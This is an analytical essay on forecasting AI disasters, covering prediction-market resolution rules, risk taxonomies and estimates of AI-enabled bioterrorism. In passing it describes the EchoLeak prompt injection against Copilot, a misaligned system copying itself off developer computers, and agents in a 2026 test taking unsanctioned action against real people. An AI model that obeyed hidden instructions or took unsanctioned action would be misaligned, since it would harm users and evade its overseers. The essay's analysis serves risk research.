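The table shows whether each of six cases would count under four sets of rules. Each disaster is assumed to be large and sudden enough to meet the thresholds, except that the market crash kills nobody. The verdicts are interpretations of the published wording, because the question creators have not ruled on these exact cases.

| Case | Metaculus, malfunction | Eterevsky | Carlini | cc6 |
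|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight software causes an airliner crash | Unclear: the software may not be AI | No, unless an advanced AI flew the plane | Unclear: the software may not be AI, and engineers approved it | Unclear: depends on whether a report calls it AI |
| An agent makes a mistake on a power grid | Yes, unless poor monitoring was the cause | Yes, even if nobody checked the agent | Yes, unless a person approved the decision | Yes, if a report names AI as a primary cause |
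| A hacker directs agents | No | Unclear: depends on how much the agents planned | Probably no: the hacker is at fault | Yes, if a report names AI as a primary cause |
| AI sends a missile to the wrong target | Unclear: officers ordered a strike, but not on that building | Yes, if manual targeting would have avoided it | No, if an officer reviewed the target | Yes, if a report names AI as a primary cause |
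| Someone releases a pathogen made with AI's help | No | Unclear: depends on what the AI contributed | Probably no: the attacker is at fault | Unclear: AI may have had no direct part in the release |
| AI trading causes a brief market crash | Unclear: temporary losses may not be damage | No | Unclear: temporary losses may not be damage | No: only deaths count |

Only the grid mistake can count under all four sets of rules, and only if certain conditions are met. Someone who expects hackers to cause most disasters could reasonably give cc6's question a high probability and the Metaculus question a low one.

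Pathogens designed with AI are hard for other market creators to classify too. The Manifold user Scrooge McDuck runs a series of markets on AI disasters of different sizes, including *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* A disaster counts only if the AI does something that most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poor judgement, and is not correctly following the orders of an authorised human. A trader asked whether a pandemic would count if it started with a bioweapon that a laboratory had designed using AI. Scrooge McDuck said in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that they had no settled answer, but would lean towards Yes if the AI was partly responsible for how infectious the pathogen was, and towards No if the laboratory's staff had made an obvious blunder.

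Traders cannot tell whether a pandemic that someone built using AI would count, although it is one of the most widely feared disasters. On Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, a commenter thought such a pandemic was the most likely way for the market to resolve Yes, but asked whether it would count.

The missile case has a real counterpart. In February 2026, a strike during a US campaign hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* puts the deaths at 150 or more and describes an AI-enabled targeting system as "reportedly implicated", with outdated target data as a possible cause. OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), another machine-written summary, states without qualification that a military AI system caused the error. The OECD warns readers not to report these summaries as its official views. The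 database's cautious wording is more justified, because neither account establishes what the AI contributed. If outdated data caused the error, officers choosing targets by hand might have made the same mistake, in which case the strike would fail Eterevsky's test.

Some questions about military AI exclude mistakes. Manifold's *Will we see the first lethal strike* resolves No if a software glitch causes the deaths or if the AI only recommends a target that a human then approves. An accidental strike could therefore raise the forecast on a malfunction question without affecting this one.

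The sources disagree on whether market crashes count. The AI Incident Database lists the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden fall in US share prices, as *Incident 28*. Eterevsky gives the same crash as an example of what does not count, because the market soon recovered. Under waterlilly's rules, economic harm from market disruption counts.

On Manifold, the market's creator usually decides cases that the question's wording leaves open. Kalshi, a commercial prediction market, gives the decision to a staff member with good judgement, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. *Mantic Monday* also points out that with thousands of markets resolving each month, some outcome is very likely to depend on an odd case that nobody planned for. Several of the main routes to an AI disaster are odd cases of this kind.

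### Why malfunction alone can have a higher forecast than all routes together

Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance of an AI malfunction disaster before 2032, while experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster by any route by 2050. The Metaculus figure is higher even though LEAP's question covers more causes and 19 more years. The main difference in the rules is the dollar threshold, which is $1 billion on Metaculus and $100 billion in LEAP. A software failure that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would count only on Metaculus.

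One person could hold both forecasts, but only by expecting many costly failures that kill few people. Any malfunction that kills 100 people also meets LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths. The extra 18 points must therefore come from futures in which a malfunction before 2032 does between $1 billion and $100 billion of damage and kills fewer than 50 people, and no AI disaster of any kind meets LEAP's thresholds by 2050.

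The gap is much wider over the same period. LEAP's medians imply a chance of about 16% by the end of 2031, compared with 80% on Metaculus, so at least 64 of those 80 percentage points would have to come from malfunctions too small to count under LEAP's rules. That is a large share but not an absurd one, because a widely used service can fail for millions of customers at once and cause billions of dollars in losses without killing anyone.

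Metaculus' 40% for the higher thresholds is harder to reconcile with LEAP. A malfunction that killed 1,000 people or did $200 billion of damage would also meet LEAP's thresholds, so it can't be more likely than LEAP's event over the same period. Yet 40% is more than twice the 16% that LEAP's experts implied for all routes. The 16% is only a product of two medians, but correcting for that is unlikely to close the gap.

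Much of the difference is probably due to who made the forecasts. LEAP surveyed selected experts and superforecasters, while the 41 people on Metaculus chose to answer that question, perhaps because they were already worried about AI. The Metaculus forecasts were also made at least seven months before LEAP's survey. LEAP deserves more weight here because it asked a much larger group the same question at the same time.

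### Thin trading and contradictory prices

Most of the Manifold markets have very few traders. Eterevsky's had 71 in October 2025, waterlilly's had 26 in May 2026, cc6's had six and the copy of Carlini's question had three. Prices in the Carlini copy implied a 64% chance that the damage would stay below 100 deaths or $100 million, but the site calculated an "expected" toll of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion. That average depends almost entirely on the 5% chance that the traders gave to the highest category, and three people's trades are weak evidence about such an extreme risk.

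Prices in separate markets can also contradict each other. In early 2025, Scrooge McDuck's markets for disasters before 2029 gave a 56% chance of at least 10,000 deaths and a 55% chance of at least 1,000. The higher death toll can't be more likely than the lower one, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Traders could have profited by correcting the prices, but each of these markets had fewer than 15 traders.

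Scrooge McDuck's series for disasters before 2040 has no such contradiction.

| Deaths from one AI disaster before 2040 | Price |
|---|---|
| At least 100 | 78% |
| At least 1,000 | 60% |
| At least 10,000 | 36% |
| At least 100,000 | 29% |
| At least 1 million | 25% |
| At least 10 million | 18% |
| At least 100 million | 16% |
| At least 1 billion | 7% |

These prices still imply a strangely high chance, 16 ÷ 36 or 44%, that if an AI disaster kills at least 10,000 people, one kills at least 100 million. Scrooge McDuck expected the risk to follow a power law, as in plagues and wars, where much larger disasters are much rarer. The traders may believe that AI disasters tend to be either modest or enormous, but the pattern could easily be an accident, because the market for 10 million deaths had only nine traders.

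It is hard to tell whether two markets' prices differ because of their rules or because they have few traders. The Manifold market *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, by the user Yaqubali, implied a 15% chance of 1 million deaths by 2040, compared with 25% in Scrooge McDuck's series. Yaqubali's rules exclude incidents in which operators knew the risks and ignored them, which should lower the price. But the market had eight traders, so one person's opinion could account for the whole difference.

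Eterevsky's Manifold market is the most active of these. Between July and October 2025, its price for an incident by the end of 2025 fell from 15% to 8%, and its price for 2026 fell from 34% to 25%, but its price for 2030 stayed at 71%. Traders may have concluded that the disaster would come later, or they may not have bothered to update the most distant forecast.

That 71% is close to Metaculus' 80%, which covers a period one year longer, although Eterevsky counts some disasters that Metaculus excludes as misuse or negligence. Many forecasters on both sites may be forecasting from the question's headline with little attention to its rules. If so, Metaculus' 80% already includes some risk from misuse and negligence, and adding a separate forecast for misuse would count part of that risk twice.

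## Can intended and unintended AI disasters be told apart?

Writers on AI risk often divide disasters into intentional misuse and unintended accidents, which are roughly malfunctions. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division covers only the last step before the harm, where a person misuses a system or a system goes wrong, though in some disasters neither happens.

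Zwetsloot and Dafoe give nuclear deterrence as one example. A state can deter a nuclear attack only if enough of its own weapons would survive to strike back. If AI helped a rival to track the state's missiles and submarines, its leaders might strike first in a crisis for fear of losing them. AI would then have made war more likely, even if neither side used it in the fighting. Similarly, if AI helps cyber attackers more than defenders, states have more reason to break into each other's networks early, and a crisis could escalate quickly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare these effects to that of the railways before the First World War. On one disputed account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped to start the war even though the trains ran as intended.

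In cases like these, changing one person's behaviour would hardly reduce the risk. If one hiker is stopped from setting off an avalanche on a steep enough slope, the next one will set it off instead.

Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, advise against adding structure as a third category. They treat structure mainly as a way of looking at any risk, so they think it makes no sense to ask what share of the risk is structural. Suppose four of ten disasters are misuse and six are malfunctions, and competitive pressure contributed to seven of the ten. Counting structure as a third category would count those seven twice, for a total of 17 disasters.

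They still found it useful to speak of risks that arise mostly from structural factors. Clarke later doubted even this, because malice, incompetence and incentives often combine and it is unclear what "mostly" means. If a firm skips tests to keep up with a competitor, an engineer misses a bug and a hacker exploits it, removing any one of the three causes might have prevented the disaster, so there is no obvious way to say what percentage each contributed.

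### The dispute over the word "accident"

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to the division for a different reason. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he says he expects companies to release dangerous systems recklessly, because most people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He argues that calling the result an accident makes it sound unpredictable, even though the developers knew about the risk and neglected it. He also rejects the term "misuse" because it implies malicious intent, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world.

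In a comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post, Krueger recommended five categories from law instead:

- *Intent*: the person wants the harm.
- *Oblique intent*: the person knows that the harm will be a side effect.
- *Recklessness*: the person knows that there is a chance of harm.
- *Negligence*: the person should have known that there was a chance of harm.
- *Accident*: nobody could have expected the person to know.

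Several people replied that calling a disaster an "accident" doesn't excuse anyone. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, noted that the official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame. Krueger agreed that Shah had a good point but maintained that people usually take the word to mean something unforeseen.

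Byrnes also defended the distinction behind the word "accident". If an AI system kills everyone, the people who switched it on either wanted that or didn't. Byrnes finds that newcomers tend to assume the deaths would be intended and need to hear that they could be unintended. Rob Bensinger made the same distinction and proposed a rule for mixed cases. If someone tries to become a dictator with AI but cannot control the system, Bensinger counts the result as an accident, because the person's goal made no difference to the outcome.

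AI disasters in war are harder to classify. Byrnes imagined two countries that each tell an AI system to win a war, and the two systems together kill everyone. Byrnes would call this neither misuse nor an accident, and agreed with Krueger that these two categories are not enough. But Byrnes considered cases where the designers' intentions are unclear exceptions that one can usually set aside.

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) thinks things naturally go wrong through a mix of the two. In Grace's example, Bob buys an AI system that will make his business thrive, although he suspects that such systems will control everything within a few hundred years. The bad outcome requires both Bob's choice and the system's unwanted goals, and the legislators who let Bob decide may also have contributed to it by accident. This is a good argument about the long-term future, but it matters less for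 a power cut or a cyberattack that kills 200 people in a week, because investigators can at least ask what particular people wanted at the time.

### Which objections matter for a forecast

The argument over the word "accident" is mostly about blame. Forecasters can write "unintended" instead, which Krueger thought would usually be better. The chance that an AI agent running a power grid fails doesn't depend on how much people would blame the company that sold it, although whether the failure counts under a forecasting question's rules can depend on negligence.

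Krueger's point about recklessness affects the forecast. If competition rewards companies for skipping precautions, unintended disasters will be more common than one would predict from the record of a carefully run industry. The same pressure can raise the risk of misuse along with the risk of malfunction, because a company in a hurry may release a system that is unreliable and has weak safeguards against criminals.

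The risks of misuse and malfunction could move in opposite directions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with people's goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants is less likely to malfunction but more useful to a terrorist. A combined forecast could therefore stay the same while the risk shifted from one route to the other.

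Structural causes also mean that some disasters fit none of the three routes. The simplest solution is to add a category for disasters that nobody intended and in which no system malfunctioned, such as the blackout in which five power companies' agents each disconnect a plant as designed. Forecasters would not have to decide whether a disaster was "mostly" structural, because any disaster that involved intent or a malfunction would go in another category.

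Without an agreed category for these disasters, writers may stretch "misuse" to cover them. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin uses the word for catastrophes that result from human decisions rather than from an AI takeover. These include wars, totalitarian rule and cascading infrastructure failures. A forecast of misuse in Martin's sense would be much higher than one limited to deliberate attacks, even if both forecasters expected the same events.

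### Schemes with more than two categories

Shah is also the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, and Dafoe is a co-author. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide the risks into four areas:

- *Misuse*: a user deliberately has the system cause harm, against the developer's wishes.
- *Misalignment*: the system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's wishes.
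- *Mistakes*: the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- *Structural risks*: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues divide malfunctions into misalignment and mistakes according to what the system "knew". They use the word very broadly, to cover any reason for the output that lies in the system or its training, even one the system could not put into words. In their example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. If the agent had instead had the maintenance record but had been rewarded in training for keeping lines at full load, the failure would be misalignment. Investigators might need to examine the model's internal activity as well as what it wrote to tell the two apart.

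Shah and colleagues chose these areas because each calls for different precautions. They expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe mistakes, so they concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They also warn that the areas overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself off the developer's computers.

The AI Risk Repository, a database at MIT, has separate labels for who causes a risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after release. Each label can also be "other". *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) applied these labels to risks from published frameworks. By March 2026 the database held 1,725 risks from 74 documents, of which 1,480 had enough detail to label. Of those, 42% were attributed to AI systems and 38% to humans, while 35% were labelled intentional and 35% unintentional.

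These percentages describe the risks people have written about, so they cannot serve as forecasts, but they do show how hard the risks are to sort. About a fifth had no clear single cause, and about 30% were neither clearly intentional nor clearly unintentional. Investigators of a real disaster would also have to find out what everyone wanted, which a written scenario can just state. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether people outside their team would choose the same labels.

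Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses seven dimensions. The table shows four of them.

| Risk | Intent | Who acts | Agents involved | Causal path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Intentional | Humans | One | Linear |
| Cyberattacks | Intentional | Variable | One | Linear |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | AI | One | Linear |
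| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Variable | Many | Non-linear |
| Environmental damage | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Linear |
| Geopolitical conflict | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Non-linear |

The other three dimensions are whether the AI succeeds or fails at what it does, whether the harm spreads to outsiders, and whether the harm is a direct effect. All seven dimensions together still do not separate every pair of risks. A cyberattack by an AI system acting alone can have the same scores as a sudden loss of control, because Chin leaves intent open for loss of control.

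Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective, and some of the scores are also debatable. For example, Chin scores weapons as intentional, but Shah and colleagues describe an AI system that does scientific research and develops something dangerous without recognising the danger. Schemes like these are more useful for recording disasters than for forecasting them, because large AI disasters are so rare that most of the MIT scheme's 27 combinations would have no past cases to provide a base rate.

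### When a system goes far beyond a harmful order

Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent to knock a competitor's website offline for a day. The agent attacks the company that hosts the website, which takes thousands of other businesses offline and causes $5 billion in damage. The owner intended harm, but not on this scale. This would count as an accident under Bensinger's rule. Google DeepMind's scheme would classify it as misuse combined with misalignment or a mistake.

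A practical test is to estimate how much damage an order would have done if the AI agent had kept to it. Suppose an owner orders an agent to take a competitor offline for a day, and the agent goes further and causes a billion-dollar disaster. The day offline might have cost the competitor $1 million, so the order alone cannot account for the disaster, and malfunction is the better label. If the owner had instead ordered an attack on a bank that would have cost $2 billion by itself, the disaster would be misuse under a $1 billion threshold, regardless of any further damage the agent caused.

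An investigator would need the exact order, the steps the agent took and an estimate of the damage if it had gone no further than ordered. Logs could supply the order and the steps. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), they can also tie an agent's behaviour to specific choices by its user. Logs cannot show whether the owner secretly hoped for more than they ordered. Experts would have to make the damage estimate.

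Logs may also include a reasoning trace, the text a model produces as it works towards an answer, which might show whether the agent predicted the wider damage. But Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) caution in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that this text does not always match the reasoning that led to the action. The person who set the task may also share responsibility. In a July 2026 cyber test, for example, agents took unsanctioned action against real people, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Cyber Daily reported that the UK institute had set tasks with no apparent solution.

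AI companies keep many logs only briefly. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of all storage.

### When a company releases a system it knows to be unreliable

Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the Uber self-driving car involved in a fatal crash in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake. The engineers feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system for the crash.

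Clarke and Whittlestone wrote that the crash could be described as an accident with structural causes. Krueger objected, finding it hard to believe that the engineers did not realise they were making the car less safe. Both can be right, because engineers can know that a system is dangerous without wanting it to hurt anyone. Nobody wanted a death, so the crash was a malfunction, but the engineers may still have been reckless.

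Knowledge and intention are harder to separate when a company sells many copies of a system. Suppose tests show that a grid agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a blackout at any one site. A company that installs it at 5,000 sites has about a 99% chance of at least one blackout a year (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). The company can be almost certain of a blackout somewhere while thinking one very unlikely at any particular site. In Krueger's legal terms, this could be recklessness or oblique intent. Slattery and colleagues define an intentional risk as an "expected outcome from pursuing a goal", so the blackout could count as intentional or unintentional under their scheme too.

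A forecaster can avoid this problem by counting a disaster as intended only if somebody set out to do harm. The company's blackouts would then be malfunctions whatever the company knew, so an investigator could classify them without establishing what it knew. The ransom attack on the hospitals would still be misuse.

To establish whether a disaster was intended, investigators would need test results, internal messages and the system's change log, which records what developers changed and when. In the Uber case, a sensor log could show that the car detected the victim, and a change log could show that someone had disabled the brake, but neither would show why that person did so.

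### When an attacker hijacks someone else's agent

In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. Suppose an attacker used a similar trick to make an AI agent that runs a power grid cause a blackout. The blackout would be misuse because the attacker intended it, but it would also fit the definition of malfunction because neither the grid's operator nor the agent's usual user did.

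The attacker's intention should decide the route, because the attacker was in effect using the agent. The agent's reason for obeying would not change the route, but knowing it would help Microsoft prevent another attack. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

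Investigators need the planted text and some sign of who planted it. A log of everything the agent read could show the text, though it might not identify the attacker. Investigation is harder if the attacker changes the agent's memory a little at a time. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends recording what an agent reads from and writes to its memory, and which tasks it passes to other agents.

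The EU's AI Act does not specifically require records of either. It requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone notices a gradual attack. They also distinguish safety reports, which cover harm a system does to others, from security reports, which cover attacks on the system. An operator who thinks the agent simply failed may file a safety report and never look for an attacker.

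Missing evidence would therefore make malfunction look more common than it is. Suppose hijacked agents cause ten large blackouts and malfunctions cause another ten, but four of the hijackings leave no trace. Investigators would count six hijackings and 14 malfunctions, and a forecaster who used their figures as a base rate would think malfunction more than twice as likely as hijacking. Public incident databases are unlikely to correct the error. Ezell and colleagues point out that these databases rely on news reports and voluntary submissions and usually lack the agents' logs.

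## How much could AI raise the risk of a deliberately caused epidemic?

An epidemic caused with AI's help would count as misuse if terrorists started it and as military use if an army did. LEAP's forecasters ranked deliberate weaponization low among the likely causes of a disaster with 50 deaths, but an epidemic could kill millions of people.

### The historical record

No known biological attack has killed 100,000 people, and *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports no suspected case either. The post, by Williams, covers the forecasts on biological risk from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Most participants counted only actual uses of biological weapons, not attempts, so their base rate was zero for most questions. The exception was attacks by states that killed at least 1,000 people, where they usually counted Japan's use of biological weapons against China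 in the Second World War.

Biological and chemical attacks by small groups have killed relatively few people. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. Chemical weapons have caused more mass killings, but mostly when governments used them. Iraqi forces killed thousands of people in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, whereas the religious group Aum Shinrikyo killed fewer than 20 in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. There appears to be no public report that ties AI to a biological or chemical attack with more than 100 deaths.

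No biological attack has killed 100,000 people in the 80 years since 1945, but that is compatible with quite different levels of risk. If the chance of such an attack had been 0.3% a year, there would have been a 79% chance of getting through those 80 years without one. At 1.5% a year, the chance would still have been 30%. The record makes a risk of 5% a year hard to believe, but forecasters can't use it to tell whether 0.3% or 1.5% is closer to the truth.

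In 2022, the median superforecaster expected non-state groups to carry out 0.038 attacks of this size by 2050 and states to carry out 0.15. Spread evenly over 28 years, those figures imply a yearly chance of about 0.14% for non-state groups and 0.54% for states, so most of the risk would come from states. The median biorisk expert expected no attacks from either, but the tournament had only 14 such experts.

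### How forecasters expected AI to change the risk

In a later study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They asked them to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then asked again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do.

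The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert first put the risk at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Some other capabilities raised the forecast by about as much. The paper describes the superforecasters' results as similar.

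These figures probably include the risk of accidents as well as misuse. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a follow-up survey that used almost the same question and counted accidental laboratory leaks as human-caused. Part of the 0.3% would also exist without AI, so the rise of 1.2 percentage points is a better guide to what AI adds.

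If the risk stayed at 1.5% a year from 2027 to 2050, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 30%, compared with the 62% that LEAP's experts gave for a large AI disaster by 2050. At 0.3% a year, it would be 7%. The study covered only 2028, though, and both AI and the defences against it could change a lot by 2050.

The experts thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Assuming that AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus, the median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed two measures:

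- AI companies keep their models' files private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.
- Governments require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and orders.

Together these measures removed about 90% of the increase. But the first measure fails if any developer publishes the files of a sufficiently capable model, because users can then remove its safeguards.

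### A condition that had already come true

Most participants thought that AI would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. The researchers then ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, notes that o3 beat 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

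Taken literally, this means the forecast should rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. Suppose a forecaster gave the condition a 10% chance and put the epidemic risk at 1.5% if it held. For the overall forecast to be 0.3%, the forecaster must have put the risk at about 0.17% if the condition didn't hold. Once the condition is true, the 0.17% no longer applies, so the forecast becomes 1.5%.

However, forecasters who expected this result in the 2030s may have pictured an AI that could also guide a beginner through real laboratory work. The result came years early, which could have meant that AI was more dangerous than they thought, or that the test was a weaker sign of danger.

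The follow-up survey supports the second explanation. Parry and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had matched the virologists, and the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the participants were different and the new question also counted epidemics that did $1 trillion of damage. The participants also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

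### From laboratory skill to expected deaths

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the 2025 study, built a model to show how a given improvement in people's abilities would change the risk. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers only individuals or very small groups who make a virus to start an epidemic, which here means at least 10,000 deaths. The model, published by the research organisation GovAI, multiplies six numbers:

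1. How many people have the relevant education and enough money.
2. What share of them could make a known virus in a laboratory.
3. What share of those could also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the police.
4. What share would try in a given year.
5. How likely a release is to become an epidemic.
6. How many people an epidemic would kill.

The table gives Righetti's estimates for the first four and their product, the expected number of successful releases a year. Where AI changes a figure, an arrow points from the estimate without the new AI capabilities to the estimate with them.

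| Group | People | Could make a virus | Could overcome other obstacles | Would try, per million people | Releases per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.006 → 0.012 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 33% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.002 → 0.044 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 33% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.0007 → 0.013 |

Of the 20 million graduates, 1%, or 200,000, could make a virus, and about 66,000 of those could also overcome the other obstacles. If 0.03 in a million of them try each year, there would be 0.002 releases a year, or one every 500 years. With AI's help, 726,000 graduates could do it and twice as large a share would try, so there would be one release every 23 years.

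Adding up the three groups gives 0.0087 releases a year without the new capabilities and 0.069 with them. Righetti estimates a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic, so the annual risk rises from 0.17% to 1.4%. The published figures of 0.15% and 1.0% are lower because they are medians from simulations in which every input varies over a range.

Righetti's headline result assumes that AI enables 10 percentage points more graduates to make a virus and also helps them plan an attack. The 10-point rise alone would increase the risk from 0.17% to 0.57%. Doubling the share of graduates who would try brings it to about 1.0%, and changes in the other two groups account for the rest of the increase. Someone who accepts the 10-point rise but doubts that AI would make more people try should therefore expect a much smaller increase than the headline result.

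Righetti's central estimate is that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people if it took off. The expected toll rises from 2,000 deaths a year to 14,000. These are averages over many years, almost all of which would have no deaths from such an attack, while a very rare one would have millions.

### The weakest inputs

Righetti rates the evidence as strong for the number of people and the number of deaths, but weak for success in the laboratory, the share who would try and the chance that a release becomes an epidemic. The share who would try is especially hard to check because researchers can't count such people from public sources. The estimates imply that, without the new capabilities, about 2.6 people worldwide would make a serious attempt each year, meaning one involving at least a month of effort. If the true number were 26, the estimated risk would be ten times higher.

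Because of these uncertainties, Righetti's 90% ranges are very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% without the new capabilities and 0.15% to 13% with them. The top of the first range is above the central estimate for the second. The ratio between the two estimates is less uncertain than either estimate. For example, if Righetti is wrong about the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, both estimates are off by the same factor, and AI still makes the risk about seven times as high.

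Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, a sixfold increase, while the 2025 study found a fivefold increase. The two results are not fully independent, because Righetti used answers from that study's participants to choose some of the model's inputs. They also describe different events, because the 2025 study included epidemics caused by states or by accident and set a death threshold ten times as high.

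### Trials with beginners in a real laboratory

The best way to improve the estimate of laboratory success is to measure *uplift*, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from AI. Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without AI, so they randomly assign volunteers to a group that has it or a group that doesn't.

AI helps novices a lot on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training in biology can perform at or above expert level with AI's help. But making a virus also takes practical work, and most earlier trials in real laboratories had ten participants or fewer.

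*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, which ran from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. One group had the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus.

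Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is imprecise, and people with AI could have been anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and a higher completion rate in 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

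The trial is also a rough check on Righetti's scenario, which requires AI to raise the success rate by 10 percentage points over three months. The counts suggest that the true success rate with AI was between 10 points lower and 7 points higher than without it. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably did not meet that requirement, although the tasks differed and the trial was a month shorter.

Those models made mistakes that newer ones avoid. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials for one task, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of them went on to use a combination and an approach that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. Bad advice therefore explains part of the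 failure that people had attributed to poor manual skill, and a new trial with 2026 models could find more uplift.

Trials like this may exaggerate the danger or understate it, and GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* leaves open which. The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to set up in secret. But they had only eight weeks, and a determined attacker could keep trying for longer.

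### How the trial changed the forecasts

Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%. Forecasters in the first study had underestimated how soon AI would match experts on a written test, while those in the second overestimated how much AI would help beginners with lab work.

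Sixty-five of the forecasters answered the question about an epidemic again after learning the results. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%; 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they put the risk at 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker faces other obstacles.

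The forecasters didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for people with AI was a 7% success rate if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The mistakes Rodriguez and colleagues found in the older models are a reason to think these forecasts are too low.

### Do few people have the intent or the skill?

Some people have long doubted that AI raises this risk much. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available studies did not support the popular concerns, given what AI models could do at the time. Hong and colleagues' main result fits that conclusion, but both findings are about models that companies have since replaced.

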